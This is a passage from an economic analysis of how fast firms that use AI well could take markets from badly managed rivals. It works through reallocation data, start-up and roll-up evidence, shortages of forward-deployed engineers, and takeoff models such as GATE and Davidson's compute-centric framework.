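Differences in productivity between firms widened while reallocation between them fell. Decker and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that firms had become more alike, which would have given customers and workers less reason to move. The decline in start-ups explains only about a quarter of the fall in reallocation. In retail, some of the fall was a sign of success, since national chains open and close shops far less often than the independents they replaced.

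Cooper and colleagues used a model of factories that choose how many people to employ each year to test four explanations: that hiring and firing workers became more expensive, that the ups and downs of business changed, that managers became more impatient, or that firms gained market power. They fitted the model to data from the 1980s and again to data from the 2000s. When they kept hiring and firing costs at their 1980s level and let everything else change, the model could no longer reproduce the 2000s data. Market power made little difference.

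Adjustment costs of this kind are inferred from behaviour. The model shows that factories acted as if changing their workforce had become more expensive, but not which law, contract or training bill was responsible. Its measure of market power also assumes that all firms charge the same markup over cost. If the most productive firms raised their markups instead of expanding, their failure to expand could wrongly appear in the model as a hiring cost. Decker and colleagues show in an appendix that anything that acts like a tax on productive firms would weaken the response in the same way.

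AI's effect depends on the cause. If the obstacle is the cost of recruiting and training people, a firm that expands by running more copies of an AI system might avoid much of it. If productive firms prefer higher margins to more customers, AI would raise their profits without moving much business to them. European evidence suggests that both can matter. Cooper and colleagues cite a study of nine European countries by Bartelsman, Lopez-Garcia and Presidente (2019), which uses differences in market power and employment protection to explain why the strength of firms' responses varies.

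### How long adopters would take to win a market

Suppose the sales of firms that use AI well grow *d* log points a year faster than those of laggards. If these firms have a share *s* of the market, the ratio of their sales to the laggards' is *s*/(1 − *s*), and the natural logarithm of that ratio rises by *d* each year. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of the market raises the ratio from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so this takes 4.39/*d* years.

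| *d* | Yearly rise in adopters' sales relative to laggards' | Years from 10 to 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 88 |
| 0.10 | 11% | 44 |
| 0.20 | 22% | 22 |
| 0.50 | 65% | 9 |
| 0.88 | 141% | 5 |

The first row describes an older factory in an ordinary industry with a lead like Cedar's. Young high-tech firms at their 1990s peak had a *d* of 0.16, which gives 27 years. Random errors in measured productivity weaken the estimated response. If they make up half of the variation, the true response is about twice the estimate, and the older factory's time would fall to 44 years. Sales may also respond more strongly than employment, because a productive firm needs fewer workers for each sale.

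Market shares in retail provide a check. According to Decker and colleagues, single-shop firms' share of American retail sales and employment fell from half in 1977 to a third in 2007, while big national chains were about 35 per cent more productive. That is a *d* of only 0.023, at which the full change would take 190 years. Walmart's share of its market rose from 9 to 27 per cent in eight years, which implies a *d* of 0.165 and 27 years for the full change. Walmart's expansion was one of the most successful in the history of retail, but it was less than a fifth as fast as a five-year takeover requires.

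These speeds limit how much growth reallocation can add. Suppose adopters produce twice as much per worker as laggards, and *d* is the difference between the two groups' annual employment growth rates. If *d* is 0.10, the movement of workers to adopters adds at most 1.7 per cent a year to output per worker, reached when adopters have about 40 per cent of the workforce. If adopters were ten times as productive, with the same *d*, the maximum would be 5.2 per cent. If they were twice as productive but *d* were 0.88, it would be 15 per cent.

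A constant *d* leaves out several things, most importantly that laggards can change. Suppose that *d* is 0.10 and that each year laggards accounting for a tenth of the group's remaining sales learn to use AI well. Adopters then go from 10 to 90 per cent of the market in about 14 years instead of 44. Most of that gain comes from laggards becoming adopters rather than from customers switching firms. Takeovers by better owners would have a similar effect.

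The adopters' advantage would also change, shrinking if AI systems became easier to install or growing if each new model helped adopters more. The calculation counts sales in dollars, so it understates the shift in output if adopters cut their prices. For example, a haulier that halves its rates and carries twice as much freight has the same sales as before.

### What protects laggards

Birch could keep its customers for years even if Cedar were far more efficient, because many markets are local. If Birch runs the only freight depot in a town, customers there have little choice. Cedar could open a second depot, but it would need enough business to cover the cost. Local markets also protect dentists, builders and nursing homes, but not firms selling software that customers can use from anywhere. AI may weaken this protection for services such as tax advice.

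Some customers who could change supplier stay out of habit, which protects the firms they buy from. Changing supplier means comparing quotes, moving records and risking a bad first month. A manufacturer may stay with a supplier that charges 10 per cent more than a rival because a late delivery would stop its production line. AI assistants that compare suppliers and handle the paperwork could make switching easier, but they would find it hard to make customers trust a new supplier.

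A firm with a wide profit margin can stay profitable even when its costs are higher than a rival's. Suppose an equipment maker sells a pump for $100 that costs $75 to make. A rival uses AI to cut its own costs to $65 and its price to $90. The equipment maker can match that price and still earn $15 a pump. It doesn't need to adopt AI until the rival's price approaches $75, and the rival may prefer to keep its margin rather than cut that far. Haulage firms have less room to cut prices. Birch's profit, for example, was only 5 per cent of its value added.

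An owner can also accept poor returns. A family with no debts can run a mediocre business for a generation, whereas a listed company with falling profits may attract a takeover bid. Family ownership may help explain why the mills in Mumbai that improved less all stayed open.

Regulation stops some rivals from entering a market. Electricity networks have exclusive territories, and doctors and lawyers need licences, so a more efficient newcomer may have to wait for permission or hire people who already have it. Public bodies such as schools and police forces are even more protected from competition because they can stay open without winning customers.

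By a rough estimate, activities with weak competition make up about 30 per cent of American GDP. Government accounts for about 11 per cent, health care for about 8, and utilities and private education together for about 3. Another 7 per cent or so is the rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay themselves, which involves no firm. The share might be nearer a fifth, since some hospitals do compete, but adding local services with few rivals could raise it above a third.

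These organisations may still use AI, but because competition is weak, rivals won't force them to use it well. If this 30 per cent of the economy grew by 2 per cent a year, the other 70 per cent would have to grow by 26 per cent for GDP growth to reach 19 per cent, the rate in a slow economic takeoff. The shielded part's share of spending would also tend to rise as everything else got cheaper, which would make fast growth harder to sustain.

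### Whether past speeds apply to very large advantages

Nearly all of these estimates come from productivity leads of less than threefold, so applying them to an AI-native firm that is ten times as productive extrapolates far beyond the data. The lead needed to reach a *d* of 0.88 depends on which past response one extends. It would be about sevenfold if customers responded as they did to Walmart, about 50-fold if firms responded as young high-tech factories did in the 2000s, and roughly a thousandfold if they responded as older factories in ordinary industries did.

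The response might also flatten as leads grow. Cooper and colleagues allowed for this when they estimated how a factory's employment reacts to a sudden change in its profitability. In their estimates for the 2000s, a factory whose profitability rises by one log point, to 2.7 times its earlier level, grows by only 2.9 percentage points more than it otherwise would. A rise of half a log point adds 2.3 points. A fall of one log point has a stronger effect, cutting employment by about 10 points. Taken literally, these estimates imply that a one-log-point rise at one factory and an equal fall at another would open a sevenfold gap in profitability but give a *d* of just 0.13, before counting closures.

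Taking that literally would be a mistake, because most sudden changes in a factory's fortunes are partly temporary, and a manager who expects a good year to end won't build a second factory. A lead from AI that owners expect to last would justify far more expansion. Past leads were also rarely large enough to push prices below a rival's running costs, the point at which an old steam mill could no longer stay in business. The response of output could therefore jump once a lead reaches some size that is rare in the data.

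Better firms can take market share only as fast as they can expand, however large their price advantage. In a five-year takeover, adopters go from 10 to 21 per cent of the market in the first year and to 39 per cent in the second. Cedar and similar hauliers would have to more than double their fleets in the first year and nearly double them again in the second. A takeover within a few years is much easier to imagine in accountancy, where an AI-native firm would mainly need computing capacity and permission to practise.

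## Reports of new firms, buyers and vendors getting around slow adopters

AI could spread before weak managers improve or their customers leave. New firms can organise their work around AI from the start, investors can buy a badly run firm and rebuild it, AI suppliers can send engineers to install their systems, and software companies can add AI to programs that a firm already uses. All four happened in 2025 and 2026, but so far on a small scale. Most of the figures come from companies that sell AI, invest in it or advise on it, and failed ventures seldom publish any.

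### Companies that have bought AI and changed little

Late in 2026, many large companies were paying for AI without having changed how they worked. *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI* (Peck, 2026) describes a private dinner where one human resources executive described inheriting a $10m AI bill with no clear explanation of what the company had got for it. Brian Elliott of Charter, the workplace consulting firm that hosted the dinner, said individual workers report gains but their companies see hardly any. For example, programmers write code faster but take as long as before to work out what to do with it.

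Bad management is only one reason for the delay. Some banks have held back because they fear hackers, or fear having to pay when an AI agent buys something the customer didn't want. A well-run bank might reasonably make the same choice.

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, concluded that AI had brought no financial benefit to American companies outside the technology industry. His evidence is that revenue per worker and profit margins have stayed flat in the S&P 500, an index of large companies, when he leaves out the seven biggest technology firms. This fits his conclusion but doesn't prove it, because the figures might have fallen without AI, and companies that used AI to cut prices would have passed the gain on to customers.

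Consultants have a reason to describe companies as lost, because such companies hire them. Anthropic also lists resistance to change inside organisations as an obstacle to its growth in the document it filed before selling shares to the public, though companies have legal reasons to list every risk in these filings. Jeff Christian, an executive recruiter, told Peck that some companies are replacing 20 to 30 per cent of their top executives because they can't lead a reorganisation around AI. Christian earns money from such replacements. If the practice is common, boards could be correcting bad management faster than competition does.

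### New firms built around AI

The best-known AI-native firms have high revenue for their size. Web Strategist's *Anatomy of a Super Lean AI Startup* (2025) lists 35 of them with average revenue of $1.6m per employee. The list covers what its compiler calls the top 1 per cent of start-ups, and the image generator Midjourney accounts for $500m of the group's total revenue of about $1.3bn. Amazon's *AWS Global Startup Trends Report reveals AI-native startups are reaching billion-dollar valuations* covers AI-native start-ups more broadly and reports that 55 per cent have revenue of more than $400,000 per employee. Amazon rents computing power to start-ups, so it has an interest in making them look successful.

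Revenue per employee exaggerates how productive these firms are. Walker, in *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever*, writes that they spend at least as much as earlier start-ups did, because payments for AI replace wages. If a start-up takes in $400,000 per employee and pays half to an AI company, its value added per worker is at most $200,000. Epoch AI notes that the measure also depends heavily on the industry, so a software company's figure is a poor guide to what an AI-native haulier could achieve.

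AI-native start-ups grow by 156 per cent a year on average, according to Amazon, against 65 per cent for start-ups in general. If an established rival grows at 5 per cent, the AI-native average gives a *d* of 0.89, almost exactly the rate adopters would need to go from 10 to 90 per cent of a market in five years. But start-ups begin with very little of their market. At this rate, a firm with a thousandth of its market would need a little over five years to reach a tenth of it, and very few companies grow that fast for five years.

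Other sources are less dramatic. Standard Metrics' *Startup Benchmarking Report*, which draws on financial data from more than 10,000 venture-backed start-ups, finds that AI companies "sometimes" grow faster. The payments company Stripe reports that businesses that joined it in 2025 grew about 50 per cent faster than those that joined in 2024, but the figure covers new businesses of every kind, so AI may explain only part of the difference.

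Amazon finds that AI-native start-ups often cluster in finance, health care, drug discovery and cybersecurity. Those that sell to existing firms in these industries still depend on the firms' managers, as when a hospital has to use a start-up's software well. A start-up that competes with hospitals by treating patients itself avoids that dependence.

*AI-native startup looking to "redesign how a law firm works"* (Rose, 2026) describes a new commercial law firm that uses AI both to run its practice and to serve clients, and that worked with more than 150 clients in its first six months. *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026) quotes a co-founder of Harvey, which sells AI for legal work, as saying that the company has more than 3,000 customers and over $400m in annual recurring revenue. That is about $130,000 per customer. On these figures, far more AI is reaching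 legal work through existing organisations than through a newcomer like the firm Rose describes.

Economists find that AI has increased the number of new firms. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites two studies in which more firms formed after ChatGPT's release in industries where AI can help with the work of founding one. The increase was more than 10 per cent in one study and about 20 per cent in the other, which also found that the new firms were smaller. AI seems to replace few of the managers a start-up needs. In *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025), executive teams at new firms shrank by only 0.8 per cent in areas the study classes as high in AI, or about one executive fewer for every 60 firms.

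The extra firms don't yet show up in payroll data. Esposito and Zhang, who both work for the AI company micro1, found that up to early 2026, newly opened workplaces had added no more jobs in industries exposed to language models than in similar industries. They note that this is consistent with AI having no effect or with its effect spreading gradually.

Payroll records also miss people who work alone. The number of American businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million jobs. If the additional businesses each took in the average for such businesses, $57,600 a year, their receipts would total about $90bn, or 0.3 per cent of GDP. Nobody has shown that AI caused the increase in these businesses.

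New firms would have to become much more numerous, or grow much faster, to matter to GDP within a few years. American firms that first hired workers in 1978 or later had 42 per cent of payroll jobs by 1998, so older firms still had most jobs after two decades of ordinary entry during the spread of computers. If 20 per cent more firms had entered over those two decades, and the extra firms had done as well as the others without taking jobs from older firms, the newer firms' share would have reached only about 47 per cent. For new firms to lead an economic takeoff, each AI-native firm would therefore have to grow far larger than earlier start-ups did.

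### Investors who buy firms and rebuild them

Buying a firm avoids having to win its customers one by one. The largest recent example is Thrive Holdings, an investment company that owns more than 70 accounting and IT support businesses and places its own engineers in them. Thrive Holdings raised more than $2bn in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Josh Kushner raised $2bn to buy the companies AI is coming for*. OpenAI owns part of Thrive Holdings and has sent employees to work in its businesses.

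Thrive reports that its AI cut the time needed to prepare tax returns by more than 30 per cent and made its IT help desks 36 times faster at resolving problems. These results are hard to interpret because no auditor has checked them and the company has not published the baselines. Its AI had processed just over 7,000 tax returns, while its accounting businesses have more than 2,000 professionals. Even if only a quarter of them prepare tax returns, that is about 14 returns each, so the AI had probably handled a small part of their work.

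Many other buyers are pursuing the same idea:

- Crete, an accounting group backed by Thrive's parent company, planned to spend over $500m on American accounting firms in two years, according to Reuters' *Thrive-backed accounting firm Crete to spend $500 million in AI roll-up* (2025).
- Numica raised $21m in equity and debt to buy small accounting firms from retiring owners and run them with AI, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Numica raises $21M to buy accounting firms from retiring US owners*, reports.
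- Long Lake, another company with Thrive's backing, buys firms that manage property for homeowner associations. Contrary Research's *The Vertical AI Playbook* lists it among several such investments.

Contrary Research also explains why some investors prefer buying firms to selling them software. Customers in traditional industries take a long time to buy software, while an owner can install AI immediately and use the higher profits to buy another firm. Suppose an investor pays five times a firm's annual profit, and AI then raises that profit by half. The investor now earns 30 per cent of the purchase price each year. If all of that profit is spent on similar firms at the same price, the group doubles in under three years, compared with almost four without the gain from AI. The price of such firms would rise if many investors tried this at once.

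Earlier evidence gives some reason to expect investors to improve management. In management surveys, mostly of manufacturers, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen found that firms owned by private equity (investment funds that buy whole companies) were better managed than family firms and about as well managed as listed companies. But the funds may have chosen firms that were already well managed. The British workplaces taken over by American firms got more out of computers afterwards, which is better evidence that a new owner can change how a firm uses technology. Those buyers ran similar businesses, though, while an investment fund may know little about accounting.

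Takeovers are also small compared with the industries involved. The United States has about 1.5 million accountants and auditors, so Thrive, with 2,000 professionals, would have to grow 75-fold to employ a tenth of them. Investors have enough money for this if the returns are good, but owners' willingness to sell is a harder limit. If buyers had to wait for retirements and owners stayed for 30 years, only about 3 per cent of firms would come up for sale each year, which is no faster than the rate at which output ordinarily moves between factories. Pressure from better-run rivals could persuade owners to sell earlier.

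### Engineers sent by suppliers

In 2026 AI suppliers began to install their systems for customers on a large scale. They use "forward-deployed" engineers, who work inside a customer's organisation, learn how it does things and build AI systems around its data. Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention* counts about $9bn in commitments from four suppliers between May and July:

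| Supplier | Money committed | People |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Blackstone and other investors (Ode) | $1.5bn | about 160 |
| OpenAI, with investors and consultancies (the Deployment Company) | $4bn | about 150 at launch |
| Amazon Web Services | $1bn | not given |
| Microsoft (Frontier Company) | $2.5bn | 6,000 |

The staff number for Ode comes from PYMNTS's *Private Equity Groups Begin Placing AI Experts in Portfolio Companies* (2026), and the one for the Deployment Company from OpenAI (2026).

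Private equity funds help the suppliers reach firms that would not have hired such engineers themselves. A fund that owns a mid-sized manufacturer can tell the manufacturer's managers to let the engineers in. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* (2026) describes the funds' companies as a ready-made sales channel, especially to mid-sized firms without AI expertise. OpenAI reports that the Deployment Company's partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, or about 13 for every engineer the Deployment Company had at launch.

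This route resembles the consulting in Mumbai, where on-site help had more lasting effects than advice alone. The Deployment Company first looks for the most valuable uses of AI, then chooses a few with the customer's leaders and builds systems for them. Weak managers can still choose badly, or neglect the system once the engineers leave. Forrester points out that a company whose data and processes come to depend on one supplier will also find it expensive to switch.

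Well-managed firms may be able to use their own staff instead of suppliers' engineers. Uber sent 30 of its best AI users to sit with its finance, legal and human resources staff for two weeks at a time. They ran 16 projects in two months, and a financial report that used to take two days now takes ten minutes. This account comes from Uber itself. The faster report also saves money only if staff do something useful with the extra time. Birch, the badly managed haulier, has no employees who could do this for their colleagues.

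### Are skilled installers the new shortage?

Suppliers have raised the money for installation more easily than they have found people to do it. At a salary of $188,000, their $9bn would pay for about 48,000 engineers for a year, before any other costs. The United States has about 17,000 forward-deployed engineers, of whom only 2,000 have consistently produced documented results for customers. Both headcounts come from a study by Christian's recruiting firm, reported in Washington Technology's *A subset of the tech talent supply crunch to watch out for* (2026). A recruiter benefits if employers think good candidates are rare, so the 2,000 figure in particular may be too low.

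Job advertisements support this. *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026) reports that employers posted more than 11 times as many openings for these engineers between January and August 2026 as in the same months of 2025, while all technology postings grew by 13 per cent. The median advertised salary was over $188,000, compared with about $145,000 for ordinary software engineers. Some of the growth may be existing work under a new name, since consultancies have installed software for decades, but employers wouldn't normally pay 30 per cent more for a new job title. In November 2026, private equity firms and AI laboratories were still working out how to hire enough engineers for their ventures and what to charge clients, according to The Information's *Anthropic's PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*.

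A rough calculation gives an idea of how serious the shortage is. Suppose four engineers need six months to reorganise the most important work at one company. The 17,000 engineers could then serve 8,500 companies a year. The United States has around 20,000 companies with at least 500 employees, which employ over half of all private-sector workers, so the engineers could serve all of them in less than two and a half years. If every team needed one of the 2,000 proven engineers, serving them all would take five years. Serving all of the roughly 120,000 companies with at least 100 employees would take 14 years with the present workforce, but only about four if the number of engineers doubled every year.

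The shortage could therefore delay AI's effects by years, but probably not by decades. Junior engineers can learn by working under experienced ones, as the recruiters suggest, and AI may take over more of the installation. A single visit would also change only part of a company's work.

Small firms would wait longest. Four engineers for six months cost about $376,000 in salaries alone, more than Birch's yearly profit of $300,000. Marc Nachmann of Goldman Sachs, an investor in Anthropic's venture, told Fortune (2026) that the venture would make such engineers available to companies that can't afford them today. It could do so if the engineers reused what they built for one haulier at the next, spreading the cost over many customers.

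### AI inside existing software, and workers who bring it with them

AI that comes as an update to existing software requires the least work from managers. The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners* reports that some companies already get advice from AI tools inside NetSuite, Oracle's business software. The software company installs the AI once for all its customers, so it could reach small firms that will never have an engineer come to set it up. But it does little for a firm with poor records. An AI tool inside a haulier's accounting software can't plan around slow unloading if only the drivers know about it. Even Copilot, which works inside Microsoft's email and document software, went largely unused at some of the companies that tried it.

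Workers can also start using AI before their employer decides anything, though few do so without encouragement. If every worker saved 6 per cent of their hours, as American users report, and turned all of that time into output, the result would be a one-time rise in output of roughly 6 per cent. Any further rise from this kind of use would require workers to save more time each.

AI specialists who change jobs can take valuable knowledge with them. In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) traced the movement of these specialists between more than 16,000 American companies from 2010 to 2023. Companies became more productive when they hired specialists from firms that had invested heavily in AI. The benefit per worker involved was two to three times as large as for other information technology.

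Specialists hired from firms with few layers of management and a habit of quickly testing products brought large gains, while those from other firms brought little. Wang and colleagues found that the specialists who brought large gains had broader skills, probably because they had worked closely with the people who used their systems. Productive firms may attract better specialists anyway, but the result held when the researchers used differences in state laws on non-compete agreements, which restrict moves to a rival.

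There are too few specialists to change most firms this way, and these data end just as chatbots were becoming common. This route would matter more if ordinary staff could bring the knowledge with them, for example if a dispatcher who had learned to work with AI at Cedar moved to Birch. Birch would first have to attract that dispatcher and then let them change how it assigns lorries.

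## Economic models and takeoff forecasts

The economist Tyler Cowen guesses that AI will raise annual economic growth by half a percentage point, while some AI forecasters expect it eventually to raise growth to 20 per cent a year or more. Cowen is optimistic about the technology itself, so they disagree mostly about what firms and institutions will do with it.

### The case for slow growth

Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, begins with the industries that change slowest. When some industries become more productive, their prices fall and a larger share of spending goes to the others, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. Government and subsidised services, such as universities, already make up a big part of the American economy, and Cowen expects them to adopt AI late and use it badly.

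Cowen also argues that human bottlenecks matter more as AI gets better. If AI finds ten times as many promising drugs, the number of new medicines still depends on how fast the regulator reviews them. In the most extreme version of this argument, the O-ring model, the worst performer in a team sets the whole team's output. People would soon be the worst performers in a team that included AI, so improving the AI would add little. Cowen told *The Economist* that the stronger AI gets, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*). Better AI models are therefore not evidence against his forecast. In a May 2026 talk, summarised in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he still expected growth to rise only from about 2 to 2.5 per cent.

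Only part of this argument concerns management. Neither better management of drug companies nor competition between them would do much to shorten the wait for regulatory approval. But Cowen also lists slow adopters and employees who hate AI, and a good manager could solve these problems or a rival could exploit them.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from the study of how innovations spread. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a method, such as the language model, from the development of products built on it, their early use, and society's later adaptation to them. They expect AI's effects to unfold over decades because the last stage requires changes to organisations, laws and norms. Badly managed firms are one of several causes of delay in their account.

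Citadel Securities' *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), by the strategist Frank Flight, supports its argument about S-curves with evidence that the share of Americans who used AI every day for work had been fairly stable. One would not expect this if AI were about to replace workers on a large scale. Flight also describes a limit unrelated to management. If firms want so much computing that running an AI system costs more than paying a worker, they will keep the worker. He suggests that AI, like earlier technologies, may only keep growth in rich countries near 2 per cent.

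Even if the number of users follows an S-curve, output may not. Once a haulier has connected its records to an AI system, it can often switch to a better model with little extra work, so the amount each user gains could keep rising after the number of users levels off.

### Whether leading firms or better AI could end the delay

Eric Crampton replied to Citadel on Offsetting Behaviour that rivals might drive out firms that fall far enough behind, so adoption could look higher when weighted by market share. So far, weighting by size makes only a moderate difference. In the Census Bureau figures that Firooz and colleagues use, 18 per cent of American firms used AI around the start of 2026, and those firms employed 32 per cent of workers.

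Crampton's example is the blogger Aella, who used Claude to make charts that Crampton thinks are better than anything from Stats NZ, New Zealand's statistics agency. This shows how much a tiny organisation can do with AI, but it is a poor example of one organisation displacing another. Stats NZ is a public body, so nobody can take over its budget by making better charts, and much of its work is collecting data that a blogger can't collect. Even private firms take decades to win a market at the speeds seen in business statistics, unless AI gives the leaders a far larger advantage than most earlier technologies did.

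Another reply to Cowen is that sufficiently capable AI would remove the friction. Tom Davidson, who models AI takeoff, considers the possibility in his *Takeoff speeds report* that adoption delays might shorten as AI improves. The economic takeoff could then be faster than the capability takeoff, because firms would adopt many postponed uses at once.

At Birch, only the drivers know how long unloading takes, and somebody has to collect that information before today's software can use it. If Birch's managers allowed it, a more capable agent could phone every driver at the end of the day, write the records itself and start assigning lorries a month later. The O-ring argument would also be much weaker, because it depends on people remaining in the chain of work.

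It is unclear when AI will be able to manage a firm. In tests in late 2026, AI agents could not yet run small businesses at a profit. The owner must also be willing to give up control, and owners who are satisfied with their own management have little reason to do so.

### A model in which firms differ

Firooz and colleagues' model has firms of different productivity that decide for themselves whether to use AI. It works as follows:

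1. Each firm sells a slightly different product. More productive firms have lower costs, so they are larger, and larger firms can charge a higher markup over cost.
2. To use AI, a firm pays a fixed cost, which stands for things like training staff and changing how it works. AI then replaces some of its ordinary labour and lowers the cost of each unit it makes.
3. A firm adopts AI if the extra profit is greater than the fixed cost. A large firm spreads that cost over more sales, so every firm above a certain productivity adopts and every firm below it does not.
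4. When AI gets better or cheaper, firms that already use it produce at lower cost and take customers from the rest.
5. Smaller firms then find that AI has become worthwhile for them too. They adopt it and win back part of the market.

Suppose AI cuts a haulier's running costs by 10 per cent but costs $300,000 a year to operate and maintain, whatever the haulier's size. A haulier with running costs of $8m saves $800,000, so it adopts AI. One with running costs of $1m would save only $100,000, so it doesn't, and it loses customers when the larger firm cuts its rates. If the yearly cost of AI falls to $50,000, the small haulier also adopts it and can match the lower rates.

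In the model, the market share of the largest tenth of firms therefore rises until about 15 per cent of firms use AI, then falls. American adoption was about 18 per cent on the measure that Firooz and colleagues chose, so they expect further adoption to reduce concentration. That conclusion is fragile, because adoption rates in other American surveys range from 7 to 78 per cent, and the model fitted to the American data has a rate of 15.2 per cent, almost exactly at the turning point.

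Data on listed companies fit the first half of the pattern. From 2010 to 2018, industries where the share of job advertisements mentioning AI skills rose by one standard deviation more also saw the top firm's share of sales rise by 8 percentage points more. From 2019 to 2025, the difference was only 0.1 points, so the link disappeared but did not reverse. Each comparison covers fewer than 90 industries and does not show causation.

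For the argument about bad management, the model is most useful for describing how laggards could catch up without being driven out. The number of firms selling goods is fixed, so no firm closes and no AI-native firm enters. "Entry" in the model means that an existing small firm starts to use AI. Firms also adopt AI whenever doing so is profitable, so the model leaves out owners like those in Mumbai, who ignored profitable improvements for years.

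The third claim in the argument, that AI brings smaller gains where management is poor, is also only partly in the model. In the main version, a firm's productivity multiplies its output by the same factor with or without AI, so AI lowers unit costs by the same percentage at every firm that adopts it. Less productive firms do not adopt AI only because they are too small to justify the fixed cost, not because they would use it badly.

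In the model, adopters keep some of the saving from cheaper AI as a higher markup instead of passing all of it on in lower prices, which is one reason for laggards to lose customers slowly. London Business School's *AI's impact depends on which firms adopt it* describes another model, in which automating only the leading firms raises their profits but not necessarily most workers' wages, while automating less advanced firms raises both wages and total productivity. If wages don't rise, Birch can keep paying its drivers and survive longer beside a much better rival.

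Firooz and colleagues compare two steady states of the economy but don't model the transition between them, so their model can't be used to predict whether the change would take three years or thirty.

### Takeoff models without differing firms

AI forecasters' models predict when the economic change will happen, but the best-known ones leave out differences between firms. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) links investment in AI to computing power, computing power to the share of tasks that AI can do, and that share to economic output. Part of the output then pays for more AI. A single imaginary planner makes all the economy's decisions, and one formula calculates output from labour and capital.

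In GATE, automation depends on "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with improvements in software. Automation begins at one level of effective compute and is complete at a higher one. Between the two levels, each tenfold increase automates an equal share of the tasks that were left when automation began. If the levels are 10,000-fold apart, a hundredfold increase from the starting level automates half of those tasks. The planner uses AI for a task as soon as the benefits exceed the costs. In the standard setting, the workers who did that task move to other work immediately.

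GATE includes some delays, because building computing capacity or other capital very quickly is expensive and the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back output. But it does not model the delay when a firm, such as a haulage company, buys an AI system and fails to reorganise around it. Epoch AI describes the planner's choices as a benchmark for an economy with minimal frictions, and lists the lack of market structure as a limitation. Growth could still exceed GATE's projections, because the model also leaves out any technological progress that AI might bring outside AI itself.

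Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimates how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. The median estimate is about three years, with a one-in-ten chance of less than 0.8 years and the same chance of more than 12.5 years.

Here, AI can "readily" do a task if the necessary changes to work would be profitable for organisations and they could make them within a year by treating them as a priority. Birch's tasks would count even if it had made no changes. Davidson's three years therefore measure what firms could do with AI, not what they will have done. The experience of hospitals that installed electronic records, and of companies that took about seven years to get the full benefit of computers, suggests that a year is optimistic for many large changes.

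Davidson acknowledges that the model ignores delays between developing AI and deploying it. When he used his judgment to adjust the results for these and other omissions, his median stayed at three years, but the one-in-ten slow case lengthened from 12.5 years to 20. The adjusted forecast is still about when AI could automate the tasks, so it doesn't include the time slow firms would take to use AI for them.

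In the model, AI progress itself also seems to depend little on ordinary firms. In Davidson's central case, the transition takes about five years, compared with about 12 if nobody used AI to speed up research or production. Most of the difference comes from AI that does research on software and computer chips. Growth in the wider economy helps mainly by giving developers more to spend, and this effect is small. Without automation, the effective compute in the largest training run would grow about 2.5-fold a year after the early surge in spending. Raising economic growth from 3 to 7 per cent at that point would increase this to about 2.6-fold.

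### Why lagging firms matter less than lagging sectors

GATE and Davidson's model leave out badly managed firms. How serious this omission is depends on whether customers can replace what those firms sell. Suppose an economy has two producers of equal weight, each making one unit. Total output is

Y = (½X₁^ρ + ½X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

X₁ and X₂ are the two producers' outputs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily buyers can replace one product with the other. Two haulage companies on the same route are close substitutes, so σ is high. Haulage and hospital care are complements, with σ below one, because cheap deliveries can't replace an operation.

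If AI makes the first producer ten times as productive and does nothing for the second, total output depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between their outputs. If σ is 5, ρ is 0.8 and 10^0.8 is 6.31. The average of 6.31 and 1 is 3.65, and total output is 3.65^1.25, or 5.05. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1. The average of 1/10 and 1 is 0.55, and total output is 1/0.55, or 1.82.

| Change at the first producer | Total output, close substitutes (σ = 5) | Total output, complements (σ = 0.5) |
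|---|---|---|
| 10 times as productive, workers stay where they are | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| 100 times as productive, workers stay where they are | 43 | 1.98 |
| Productivity rises without limit, workers stay where they are | No limit | 2 |
| 10 times as productive, workers can move | 8.4 | 2.3 |

When the products are close substitutes, the laggard, which AI has not improved, hardly holds the economy back. If workers can move, almost all of them go to the better producer. When the products are complements, workers move to the laggard instead, because its output is now the scarce one, and its share of the workforce rises from half to about three quarters. If workers stay where they are, buyers spend 14 per cent of their money on the laggard when the products are close substitutes and 91 per cent when they are complements, an extreme form of Cowen's cost disease.

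The values of σ in the models support this distinction. Firooz and colleagues set σ at about 7 for competing firms of average size, while Davidson's best guess for different tasks works out at about 0.67. On that guess, automating half of all tasks would at least double output, because workers could concentrate on the other half, but could never raise it more than eightfold, however many AI systems there were. Davidson also suggests, as a "wild guess", that unlimited AI able to do every cognitive task would raise output about sixfold if the stock of machines and buildings stayed the same.

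The economist Charles Jones uses the term "weak links" for steps that limit what the other steps can produce. Birch is usually not a weak link, because customers can use Cedar instead. A drug regulator is a weak link, because a company can't take its application to a faster regulator. The slow-growth argument is therefore stronger for whole sectors that lag, such as government and parts of health care, than for lagging firms that have good competitors.

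A single firm can still be a weak link if nobody else makes what it sells. A car factory may depend on one supplier for a particular valve, and if that supplier is badly run, the factory can't speed up until it finds or trains another. An industry also behaves like a lagging sector if all its firms are badly managed. The table assumes that the better producer can already supply ten times as much. Cedar would need more lorries, so Birch would hold back total output until Cedar had bought them. To grow fast, an industry needs a few firms that use AI well and can expand, but it doesn't need every firm to be well managed.

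### Why a capability takeoff may need only a few laboratories

An AI laboratory can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready, without waiting for customers to reorganise. If a few well-run laboratories do this successfully, AI capabilities can improve faster while most firms carry on as before.

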